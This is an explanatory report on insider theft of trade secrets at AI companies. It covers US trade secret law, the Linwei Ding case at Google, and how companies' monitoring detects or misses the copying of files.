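# How AI companies detect insider theft and what the FBI adds

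## What counts as insider theft, and who investigates it

Insider theft is the taking of confidential material by someone whose job gave them access to it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence or self-driving cars have valuable material to protect, such as chip designs, source code and internal documents on how to make thousands of processors work as one machine. Employees of several of these companies have copied such files, sometimes while preparing to join or found a rival. The cases below come from Google, Apple, the self-driving-car company Waymo, the carmaker Tesla, the French car-parts supplier Valeo and Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

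Unlike a hacker, an insider already has permission to see the material they steal. Linwei Ding, whose case is the best documented in this report, was a Google engineer who wrote software for the company's supercomputing data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to see confidential documents about the centers' hardware and software, including chip specifications. His employment agreement barred him from using this material except for Google's benefit and from keeping copies after he left. A log entry showing that an engineer opened a design file is therefore weak evidence of theft, and a company trying to detect theft has to look at where the material goes next.

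### When confidential information is a trade secret

A lot of insider theft is not a federal crime. An employee who leaves with a copy of the holiday schedule has taken confidential material but almost certainly not a trade secret. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers designs, prototypes, processes and code, however they are stored. *Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states), requires that the information actually be secret, that its owner have taken reasonable measures to protect it, and that it derive actual or potential economic value from being secret.

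Until 2016, the statute defined secrecy by what "the public" knew or could readily find out, so a technique familiar to every specialist in an industry might still have counted as secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that Congress then replaced "the public" with another person who could profit from disclosing or using the information. If rival chip designers already know a method, it is not a trade secret, even if nobody else would understand it. A new combination of publicly known pieces can still qualify.

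The indictment of Ding lists reasonable measures such as guards, badge readers, two-factor authentication, staff training, signed confidentiality terms, and a rule that limited the most sensitive files to employees whose duties related to the relevant technology. Google also ran data loss prevention, which is software that logs transfers of company data and blocks or flags those that match its rules. Few companies could match the whole list, and the law does not require them to. The U.S. Department of Justice's guide for victims, *Reporting Intellectual Property Crime* (2018), includes questions about many of these precautions but says that no company has to take all or even most of them. According to the Ninth Circuit, prosecutors also do not have to prove that the secret never got out. A company can therefore meet the test even if one of its employees got past its defenses.

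The same jury instruction excludes the personal skills, talents and abilities that an employee develops at work, but specific facts may qualify even if the employee carries them away only in memory. Prosecutors know that this line is hard to draw when people move between companies in one field. The Congressional Research Service quotes Justice Department advice that tangible evidence of copying helps to defeat the defense that "great minds think alike". This partly explains why file transfers matter so much in these cases.

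### The two federal crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offenses in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Trade secret theft (section 1832) means taking a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that the owner will be injured. Economic espionage (section 1831) means taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The table draws on the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the section that follows it, and on the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions, *Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* and *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*.

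| What prosecutors must prove | Trade secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving a trade secret without authorization | The same |
| Who stands to gain | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
| Kind of gain | Economic | Any kind, including strategic or reputational |
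| State of mind about the gain | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Injury to the owner | The defendant intended it or knew it would follow | Not required |
| Link to interstate or foreign commerce | Required | Not required |
| **Maximum penalties** | | |
| Prison, for each count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Fine for an individual | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater |

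Trade secret theft and economic espionage cover the same acts, but economic espionage requires that the person intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Suppose an engineer uploads chip specifications to a private account. If she means to use them at a start-up in Texas and knows that this will harm her employer, she has committed trade secret theft. If she means them for a foreign government's laboratory, the same upload is economic espionage, and prosecutors don't have to show anything about harm to her employer.

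A company abroad is a "foreign instrumentality" only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it, and a "foreign agent" has to be acting for a government. A private start-up in Beijing is neither, so an employee who copies files for it commits trade secret theft rather than economic espionage, unless prosecutors can also prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body under its control. Ding faced seven counts of each offence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The release predates the court's decision of August 2026 to clear him of the espionage counts.

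The table makes the required link between the theft and a foreign government look clearer than it is. The statute requires only that the person intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. But the official comment on the Ninth Circuit instruction, quoting earlier appeals rulings, limits the statute to cases with "evidence of foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity", which seems to be a much stricter requirement.

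Trade secret theft carries the lower maximum penalty but has more elements, three of which concern the defendant's state of mind: he must intend to economically benefit someone other than the owner, intend or know that the owner will be injured, and take the secret knowingly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the injury requirement is met if the defendant was practically certain that the owner would suffer some disadvantage, even if he bore no malice and the owner lost no money. An engineer who takes designs to a direct competitor would find it hard to deny knowing that this would put the owner at a disadvantage.

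The word "knowingly" has been harder to interpret. It could mean that the defendant must have known the files were a trade secret, or only that they belonged to someone else and were confidential. The Justice Department takes the second view, and in 2023 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that knowing the information was proprietary was enough. But in a 2009 economic espionage case, a trial judge in California required proof that the defendant knew he possessed a trade secret.

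Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime. For either charge, prosecutors do not have to prove that the material was actually a trade secret if the defendant reasonably believed that it was.

### The civil route

Since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company that owns a trade secret has been able to sue in federal court without a prosecutor. Before that, only the Attorney General could bring a civil action under the 1996 act, and companies had to rely mainly on state law to sue.

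A prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, while a company that sues ordinarily has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. The company also has less to prove. It does not have to show that anyone meant to injure it, only that there was "misappropriation", which includes acquiring a trade secret when one knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Improper means include breaching a duty of secrecy, such as the duty in a confidentiality agreement, but not reverse engineering or independent invention. These differences matter most for the new employer, because a rival that ignored obvious signs that its recruit had brought stolen files may be liable in a lawsuit on evidence that would not support a conviction.

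Civil suits and prosecutions differ in their remedies as well as their standard of proof. A civil judge cannot imprison an engineer for misappropriation. The U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section lets the court award the company its actual losses plus any unjust enrichment not counted in those losses, or else a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court may add up to twice that award, as well as attorney's fees. In a prosecution, a fine goes to the government, but the sentencing court must also order the defendant to compensate the victim.

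For a company whose files have just been taken, an injunction may be worth more than money, because it can stop a former employee or a rival from using them. However, a court may not use an injunction to prevent someone from taking a new job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property without first hearing the other side. The company has to show, among other things, that the person holding the material would evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. A federal officer carries out the seizure, and the company may not take part. The order does not allow a general search of a former employee's home. The court must hold a hearing within seven days unless the affected parties agree to another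 date, and the company must post security in case the seizure turns out to be wrongful.

The company and prosecutors also have different time limits. The company has three years to sue from the date it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Prosecutors have five years for most intellectual property crimes, with extensions in some circumstances, according to the U.S. Department of Justice guide.

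### Who does what

The investigation starts inside the company, where security staff run the monitoring software, follow up its alerts and examine the employee's laptop and access records. Company lawyers handle the confidentiality agreements, advise on the inquiry, and weigh whether to sue, make a referral (a report of a suspected crime to the FBI or a federal prosecutor), or do both. The government depends heavily on this stage because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice guide, victims are often in the best position to detect a theft, and in many cases the authorities cannot act until someone reports it.

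Companies usually refer cases to a nearby federal office. The FBI has 56 field offices, and the guide encourages companies to get to know an agent at their local one before anything goes wrong. A company can also approach the US Attorney's Office, which prosecutes federal crimes in its district. There were 93 such offices in 2018, each with at least one prosecutor who specialized in computer crime and intellectual property.

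*Economic Espionage*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, gives the FBI primary responsibility for investigating both offenses. Prosecutors decide whether to seek charges, and the chapter cautions that Congress did not intend every theft of trade secrets to become a federal case. It tells them to weigh the scope of the crime, including any sign of a foreign government's involvement; the economic injury to the owner; the type of secret; how effective a civil suit would be; and the deterrent value of a prosecution. The option of a civil suit should not decide the matter by itself, since a victim of trade secret theft can almost always sue.

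The Justice Department's National Security Division supervises economic espionage prosecutions under section 1831 through its Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, and the division's head must approve the charge. For trade secret theft, the manual only urges local prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime specialists. The U.S. Department of Justice release on Ding mentions all of these bodies except the computer crime specialists. The FBI investigated, with its San Francisco field office involved, and prosecutors from the Northern District of California tried the case with a lawyer from the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section.

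### Three ways to measure delay

Months can pass between the first copied file and the first call to the FBI. Three intervals help show where that time went. Detection lag is the time from the first known taking to the company's first alert about that employee. Discovery lag is the time from the first known taking to the company's discovery of the main body of what the employee took. Referral lag is the time from the company's first alert to its referral to the FBI.

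In an invented example, an engineer copies her first design file on March 1 and continues through the spring. On June 9 the company's software flags one upload. Her explanation sounds plausible, but an investigator keeps checking older logs and on June 19 finds hundreds of earlier transfers. The company's lawyers call the FBI on June 29. Measured from the first copy, the detection lag is 100 days and the discovery lag is 110 days. The referral lag, measured from the flag, is 20 days.

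If the investigator had accepted her explanation and closed the file, the detection lag would still be 100 days, but the discovery lag would have kept growing. A company can notice an employee long before it learns what the employee has taken. The first two figures are also minimums, because they start from the earliest known taking. If a later search of her home turned up a drive with files she had copied in January, both would lengthen by weeks.

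## The Google case from first upload to arrest

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and began uploading its confidential files to a private account three years later. Two indictments describe most of what followed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged him with four counts of trade secret theft, and the superseding indictment of February 2025 raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but in August the judge acquitted him of economic espionage.

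Ding's lawyers did not contest the basic events. "Yes, Linwei took notes. Yes, he started a business in China," one of them, Lora Krsulich, told the jury, according to The Wire China, a magazine whose reporter attended the trial. The two sides disputed whether the notes contained trade secrets and what Ding meant to do with them.

### A year of uploads

Ding was looking for work in China well before he took anything. He began exchanging messages with a Chinese recruiter in August 2020, and by early 2022 the recruiter had put him in touch with six companies, none of which hired him. The recruiter reported that one of them thought he had too little experience developing graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models. In April 2022 the recruiter passed on an invitation from Yuan Ye, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, who wanted a chief technology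 officer. Ding and Yuan spoke in May.

On May 21, 2022, Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal Google Cloud account. He had copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which removed markings that Google's monitoring software relied on. He did the same in June and July. The Wire China reported that he had uploaded nearly 600 documents by then, and prosecutors said 55 of them were trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded a second batch of trade secrets in 2023, around the time he was founding a company. He made the last upload in this series on May 2, 2023.

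In emails that began on June 13, 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Yuan offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and stock, to join Rongshu. Ding accepted without telling Google. He was in China from October 29, 2022, to March 25, 2023, and from December he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In April 2023 Yuan told potential investors that Ding was the company's chief technology officer.

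The timing of the uploads suggests that Ding was copying with his next job in mind, but it doesn't show that he used the files there. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded them to anyone, and his lawyers described them as personal notes that helped him remember what he had learned at work. Ding himself had distinguished knowledge from documents in August 2022, while he was still at Google and copying its documents. Yuan had asked him to brief Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job.

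### What the files described

The files concerned the infrastructure Google uses to train and run its AI models. The superseding indictment lists seven categories of trade secret, none of which covers a model itself. The categories fall into three groups.

Three of them concerned the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google designs to speed up AI calculations. The files gave specifications for its four main components: the core that does most of the processing, a second core for calculations on sparse data, the connection to the chip's memory, and the link through which chips exchange data. Other files covered the machines that house several TPUs and the software that manages them.

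Two categories of alleged secrets concern GPUs. Google buys these chips from another company, so the alleged secrets were in the custom machines it had built around them and the software that lets thousands of GPUs communicate and divide up work.

The last two concern Google's SmartNIC, a network card that takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor. One covers the design of a chip component that moves large amounts of data across the network with little delay, and the other covers the software.

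A large AI model does not fit on a single chip, so engineers divide the training among thousands of chips, which must exchange data constantly and sit idle if the network or the scheduling is poor. The first indictment had a separate count for the scheduling software, called the Cluster Management System, which prosecutors described as the "brain" of Google's data centers. The second had no separate category for it, but its TPU and GPU software categories both included programs that assign chips to different jobs. SmartNICs appeared only in the second indictment.

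The number of files prosecutors alleged also grew between the indictments, from "more than 500" confidential files in March 2024 to "more than 1,000" in February 2025. They didn't explain the increase in either document. Later copying can't be the reason, because both indictments describe the same account and the same dates. The FBI obtained a warrant for the account's contents only 52 days before the first indictment, so the most likely explanation is that investigators were still working through them. By the trial, the figure was 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

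Ding took more than 1,000 confidential files, but even the government claimed that far fewer were trade secrets. Prosecutors built the case on 105 documents, and the U.S. Department of Justice put the trade secret material at more than 2,000 pages. The jury seems to have accepted only a small part of that. Ding's lawyers wrote in their request for a new trial that jurors had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets not proved, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret case* (2026). If the defense's count is right, the convictions rest on 15 trade secrets.

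### A company of his own

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ding and Yuan changed their plans for Rongshu. They proposed building a supercomputer for training language models and sought $5 million to $8 million from investors. Several large Chinese investors met them in April 2023 and declined to invest. One wanted more detail on how the system would work to judge whether the plan was feasible. Ding left Rongshu later that month.

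Prosecutors alleged that by May 30, 2023, Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and was acting as its chief executive. The Wire China dates the company's incorporation to October, so he may have run it for some months before it legally existed. The company proposed to build a cluster management system, the kind of software Google used to coordinate its chips. On May 30, Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that trains and funds start-ups.

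The application required two references. Prosecutors said Ding named a Google vice president he had never met and gave an email address he controlled. When a MiraclePlus intern emailed to ask for a call, the supposed vice president agreed, and the next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place. An FBI agent told jurors about the false account and the program, according to the trial summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

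MiraclePlus also wanted a demonstration video. On August 19, 2023, Ding uploaded one from his work computer to his personal account and made it viewable by anyone with the link. His transfers to private accounts therefore had not stopped entirely in May. Prosecutors alleged that the video showed him explaining technology that Google had built. Google's logs recorded the upload and, three days later, a MiraclePlus executive watching the video.

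On November 20, 2023, Ding signed seven percent of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for investment. Four days later he presented the company at MiraclePlus's investor conference in Beijing. His slides credited his team with developing Google's platform of tens of thousands of "cards" (circuit boards that carry AI chips) and described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build one. The following week he circulated a company document that said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

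Ding seems to have understood the risk. When a colleague praised their pitch, he answered, "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." But he did not keep Zhisuan secret in China. The day after the conference, MiraclePlus published a summary of Zhisuan's plans with a biography of Ding that mentioned his work at Google. Anyone at Google who could read Chinese and searched for his name might have found it more than a month before Google acted.

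### The first alert and the affidavit

On December 2, 2023, while still in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, called Ding by video on December 8 at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he didn't think Ding was in the office. Ding told him that he had saved the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. Ding then signed a self-deletion affidavit stating that he had searched his devices and accounts for non-public Google information and permanently destroyed every copy, and Fuller closed the case.

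Ding had not mentioned the earlier uploads or his two companies. The files were still in his first account. Prosecutors later showed that he downloaded the trade secrets from that account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so the download came days after he signed the affidavit.

Google's entry records did not show that Ding was abroad, because he had given his badge to an intern before leaving for China and asked her to scan it from time to time. She did so on December 4, 6 and 8. The third scan fell on the day of the video call, so the records placed Ding at the office in California while he was in China, talking to an investigator. The laptop's internet address should have exposed the contradiction, but Google did not act on it. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up. She also said that scanning a colleague's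 badge was not unusual after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023, so the request may not have seemed suspicious to her.

On December 14, Ding booked a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Beijing for January 7, 2024, without Google's knowledge. He returned to California late in the month and on December 26 emailed his manager that he was resigning, with January 5 as his last day.

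### A tip from outside

Google learned of the Beijing presentation on or about December 29, according to both indictments, but prosecutors did not explain how in either one. In its trial coverage, The Wire China reported that word reached Google's security team from outside the company late on December 28, and that the source remains unknown. It could have been an investor, a rival, a colleague who had seen the MiraclePlus article, or someone else.

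Ding had spent part of that day trying to open a series of internal documents, including some he had no permission to see. According to the magazine, the tip set off the inquiry, not these attempts.

About an hour after it arrived, Google cut off Ding's network access, but his laptop kept working. He entered the Sunnyvale campus at 7:30 the next morning with a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. At about 8 a.m. he deleted the PDFs he had made from his notes, emptied the trash folder and removed the voice-changing program. Google locked the laptop remotely half an hour later.

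The deletion did not hide the uploads, because Google kept records of network activity on its own systems. Investigators searched Ding's history that day and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Many of the file names matched internal code names for Google's AI chips. The investigators also reviewed camera footage from the entrance to his building and saw the intern scanning Ding's badge. Google had held most of this evidence for months but started looking only after the tip.

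### The referral and the arrest

Google's security staff collected Ding's work laptop and phone from his home on January 4, 2024. Neither indictment gives the date of the referral to the FBI. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) quotes a Google spokesman who told reporters only that the company had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement". The Wire China gives the date as January 5, the only precise date in the trial coverage, but this may refer to a formal step that followed earlier calls.

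FBI agents discovered that Ding had a flight in two days and rushed to get a search warrant. They entered his home at about 6 a.m. on January 6, at most 30 hours after the reported referral. Robert Tripp, who headed the FBI's San Francisco office, said in a U.S. Department of Justice statement after the arrest that the bureau could speed up urgent investigations when it had a "pre-established relationship" with a company. The speed of the search fits his claim, though he was promoting the FBI's work with local companies.

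The agents did not arrest Ding that day. They seized his electronic devices and took his passport, so he could not board the flight even though they told him he was legally free to travel, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025). A week later, on January 13, the FBI executed a second warrant for the contents of both personal accounts. In the first account, it found the confidential files that Ding had sworn he no longer had.

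A grand jury indicted him on March 5. FBI agents arrested him the next morning at his home in Newark, California.

### How long each step took

| Interval | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | First known upload, May 21, 2022 | First alert, December 2–8, 2023 | 560–566 |
| Discovery lag | First known upload, May 21, 2022 | Google finds the earlier uploads, December 29, 2023 | 587 |
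| Referral lag | First alert, December 2–8, 2023 | Reported referral, January 5, 2024 | 28–34 |
| Discovery to home search | December 29, 2023 | January 6, 2024 | 8 |
| Home search to planned flight | January 6, 2024 | January 7, 2024 | 1 |
| Home search to indictment | January 6, 2024 | March 5, 2024 | 59 |

The detection lag is given as a range because prosecutors dated the December upload and the interview but not the alert between them. Both ends of the range are measured from Ding's first upload of confidential files. Measuring from the earliest charged theft, on June 1, 2022, would make the lag eleven days shorter.

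Google reacted to the December upload of 66 files in less than a week, much faster than it had noticed the earlier ones. The main series of uploads lasted 346 days and had ended seven months before the company first suspected Ding.

Most of the delay in the referral came from Google closing the case too early. For three weeks after the interview, Google believed it had dealt with the problem. Then it discovered the earlier uploads, and it reportedly made the referral seven days later. If Google had taken another ten days, Ding could already have been on his way to Beijing.

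## How company monitoring finds copying, and why it misses some

Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads from the first day, but nobody at the company examined them until a tip arrived 19 months later. Recording what employees do is easier than finding theft in the records. Software has to pick out the few that suggest theft, and an analyst has to decide whether any of them justifies an inquiry.

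### What a company records

The U.S. Department of Justice described Google's controls in the superseding indictment. Google logged employees' activity on its network, including file transfers to storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It identified every device before allowing it to connect. It also recorded the time and place of badge scans, the internet addresses of logins, and the use of two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Google collected the badge and login records in one database, where automated tools and human analysts checked for signs of malicious activity.

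Pooling the records helps because most of them mean little on their own. An employee who logs in at midnight may just be finishing a project. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) describes a simulated company built for testing detection software. One of its scenarios is a "ghost login", in which someone logs in and then does nothing. The clue is the missing activity, which an analyst can find only by comparing the login records with the other logs.

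Many companies record much less than Google did. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports that only 36 percent of organizations have comprehensive monitoring for insider threats. The indictment may also make Google's controls look stronger than they were, since prosecutors had to prove that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The prosecutors listed the controls but gave no figures on how often they worked.

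### From a record to an alert

The simplest way to turn a record into an alert is a rule written in advance, such as a limit of 500 files per transfer. In *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips mentions that data loss prevention tools can detect large downloads, the use of external devices and unusual emailing of code. Rules are easy to explain to an employee or a court, but Yu and colleagues point out that staff have to keep rewriting them, and that false alarms can become frequent when a company changes its systems.

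Anomaly-scoring software learns what is normal for an employee, or for people in similar jobs, and scores new activity by how far it departs from that, so it doesn't need a fixed limit. One simple score takes the number of files the employee opened that day, subtracts their daily average, and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies.

Suppose an engineer opens an average of 20 design files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. A day with 60 files is 8 standard deviations above her average, far outside her usual range. A day with 25 files is only 1 standard deviation above it, which is too ordinary to flag, but five extra files a day add up to 1,200 in 240 working days. If she was already copying files during the period the software used to calculate her normal activity, it will treat the copying as normal.

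Google noticed Ding's upload in December 2023 but missed an earlier one, and the content of the files is a likelier explanation than their number or the type of destination. Some of the December files contained information about Google employees, and the earlier ones lacked the markings that Google's software looked for. The earlier upload was larger, with 129 files on the first day compared with 66 in December, and both times Ding used a personal account on one of Google's own storage services.

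Detection also depends on how long a period the software or analyst examines at once. Flynt's simulated thief copies 15 to 80 files to a folder one night, compresses them the next, and moves the archive to a cloud folder or a removable drive on the third. Anyone who reviews one day at a time will miss the connection between these steps. Flynt therefore gave the AI models he tested a seven-day window, but that would have covered only a small part of Ding's uploads, which continued for almost a year.

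An analyst who receives an alert has to find out whether the employee's job required the files, where they went, and whether colleagues do the same thing. Many alerts have innocent explanations, and others show only that someone broke a company rule, which is not necessarily a crime. Lora Krsulich, one of Ding's lawyers, relied on this distinction when she told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime, Bloomberg Government reported. Analysts can also misjudge an alert, as Google's investigator did when he accepted Ding's explanation in December 2023.

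### Documents without markings

A Google security manager testified on January 13, 2026, the second day of the trial, that Ding had evaded the company's internal security systems. He said his investigation showed that Ding did this by copying the material in a way that removed information identifying Google as its author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*).

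A system that relies on markings can fail even when nobody removes them, because employees may not have applied them correctly. Ding's lawyers argued that this had happened at Google. One of them, Grant Fondo, told the jury in his closing argument that "no one seemed to know what the system was" for rating documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defense said that some of the 105 documents at issue had no confidentiality notice. It also complained that people marked things unnecessarily, such as a cartoon labeled "Confidential".

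If monitoring software looks for labels, an unlabeled chip specification can leave the network without an alert. The software also flags cartoons that were labeled by mistake, which wastes an analyst's time. After enough of these false alerts, the analyst may stop taking the label seriously.

The defense also said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents. That is hard to reconcile with the indictment, which says that Google restricted access to the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to the subject. Fondo was arguing for an acquittal and had reason to make Google look careless, and the jury convicted Ding anyway. But if Fondo was right about access, Google could have learned almost nothing from seeing that someone had opened one of these documents.

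Software can also check for copying without relying on labels, by comparing the text of an outgoing file with the text of the company's documents. But engineers constantly quote internal documents in notes and messages, and each quotation could set off an alert.

### Why the badge scans did not expose Ding

Google had a system to detect when an employee appeared to be in two places at once. If someone used an employee's account from an internet address registered in one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another, it was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

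Ding's arrangement with his former intern should have made this alert more likely. If an employee logs in from China and nobody scans his badge, there is no scan to compare with the login, so there is no mismatch. Ding's badge was scanned in California on December 4, 6 and 8, which created a mismatch if he was using Google's network on those days from an address registered in China. The scans could not have exposed the upload on Saturday, December 2, because the first scan Google found was two days later.

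Prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether the signal triggered an alert. It may have done so, and the alert may have been overlooked among others. Ding may also have used a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through another computer so that websites and company systems record that computer's internet address instead of the user's. If that address was in California, his login would have matched his badge scans, and the scans would have made his false location more convincing.

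VPNs are known to make location checks unreliable. Users can hide their internet addresses with VPNs and anonymizing services, so *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (2018) describes techniques for verifying where a computer really is. The security company Ping Identity says in *Impossible Travel 101* that its own type of location alert can also give false alarms when an employee uses a VPN or when the database that links addresses to places contains errors. It recommends combining the alert with other evidence, and it sells a product that does this. A security team that has seen hundreds of mismatches caused by VPNs may be slow to investigate another one.

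Google also automatically limited network access for employees traveling to certain countries, including China, and told employees to report remote work from abroad. Ding still uploaded 66 files while he was in China. The limits may not have covered those files, or Google's systems may not have detected that he was there.

A badge scan shows where the badge is, and only the camera at the entrance could show who was holding it. Checking the footage for every employee's scans would be an enormous job, but by December 8 Google had an open inquiry into Ding and would have needed to check only his. If the investigator had compared that week's footage, badge scans and login addresses, he might have discovered before closing the case that Ding was abroad.

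### Why most alerts are false

Even good software produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. In an invented example, a company has 100,000 employees, five of whom are stealing trade secrets. Its software flags 80 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. The table compares checking all employees with checking only the 10,000 who leave that year, assuming that four of the five thieves are among them.

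| Illustration with invented numbers | All staff | Leavers only |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Thieves among them | 5 | 4 |
| Expected number of thieves flagged | 4 | 3.2 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Total alerts | About 1,004 | About 103 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.4% (1 in 251) | 3.1% (1 in 32) |

The share of alerts that are real is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of thieves among the people checked, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. For the whole staff, *b* is 0.005 percent, so even a small *f* produces far more false alerts than real ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.004 percent, or one innocent employee in 25,000.

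Improving the detection rate would barely reduce the proportion of false alarms. If the software caught all five thieves, 5 of 1,005 alerts would be real instead of 4 of 1,004.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the software makes its decision. The example assumes one decision per employee per year. If the 1 percent rate applied to each working day instead, the security team would receive about 1,000 false alarms every day.

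A company can reduce false alarms by requiring two kinds of evidence before raising an alert. Suppose it adds a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests make mistakes independently. Only about ten innocent employees would fail both, along with 3.2 of the five thieves, so roughly 3 of 13 alerts would be real. That is a much higher share than with one test, but the company would miss almost one more thief. In practice the gain would be smaller because the mistakes are not independent. An innocent engineer with a deadline may both work at night and download more files than usual.

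### Why companies concentrate on leavers

If the invented company checks only employees who are leaving, it has about 900 fewer alerts to review and misses, on average, less than one additional thief. At two hours per alert, the work falls from about 2,000 hours, a full working year for one analyst, to about 200. Exit reviews such as Apple's follow this logic. A resignation also gives the company a natural occasion to collect the employee's devices and ask questions.

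Limiting the review to employees who resign works only if most thieves resign, and do so soon enough after copying. The review misses an employee who copies files for a rival and stays in the job. An employee who resigns a year after copying has had a year to use the files or pass them on, and the company can then only limit the damage.

An exit review must also look back far enough. Ding resigned 19 months after his first upload and almost eight months after the main series ended. A review of his last 90 days would have found the December files but none of the uploads from 2022 and early 2023. Extending every review to two years would solve that problem, but analysts would then have many more late nights and large downloads to explain for each employee.

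### What recent research has measured

Companies rarely publish their employees' logs, so researchers test detection software mostly on simulated ones. The standard dataset, CERT, simulates logins, emails, web browsing and file access at a fictional organization. Yu and colleagues describe the behavior in it as repetitive and the content as thin. Another dataset, TWOS, recorded real people, but they were six teams of students in a five-day competition.

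Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines the share of thieves caught (recall) with the share of alerts that are real (precision). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. In the example with 100,000 employees, recall is 80 percent but precision is 0.4 percent, which gives an F1 of only about 0.008.

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, makes the same software look much better. It would be 99 percent accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.995 percent accurate. Flynt cites a 2025 system by Elbasheer and Akinfaderin that analyzes an employee's actions in order and reached 96.61 percent accuracy on CERT data. A company can't work out from that figure alone how many of its alerts would be false.

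CERT may also be too easy a test. Yu and colleagues used AI agents to play the employees of a technology company, a finance corporation and a medical institution, each with 20 people, over a simulated month. Some agents carried out attacks, including theft of intellectual property, while keeping up their ordinary work. Existing detection methods averaged an F1 of 0.83 on the resulting logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT. All of them did significantly worse on data that differed from their training data. This matters for any company that buys software trained elsewhere or reorganizes after installing it.

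Even scores on CERT are hard to compare. Flynt says the best result he knows of on one version of the dataset is an F1 of 0.8941, which Song and colleagues achieved in 2025. Yu and colleagues give a much higher average of 0.99 for existing methods. The two figures may come from different versions or different ways of counting, but a buyer who saw only one would get a misleading idea of the field.

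The number of false alarms per day is more useful to a security team. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tested a system that required several kinds of evidence, including behavior, email and the order of events, before it raised an alert. On CERT data, false alarms fell from 79.72 a day with simple rules and thresholds to 6.32, which would still be about 2,300 a year. Another method produced only 0.42 false alarms a day but caught almost nobody. The paper calls CERT a real enterprise dataset, but according to Flynt, and to Yu and colleagues, it isn't one, so the results don't show that the method would work at an actual company.

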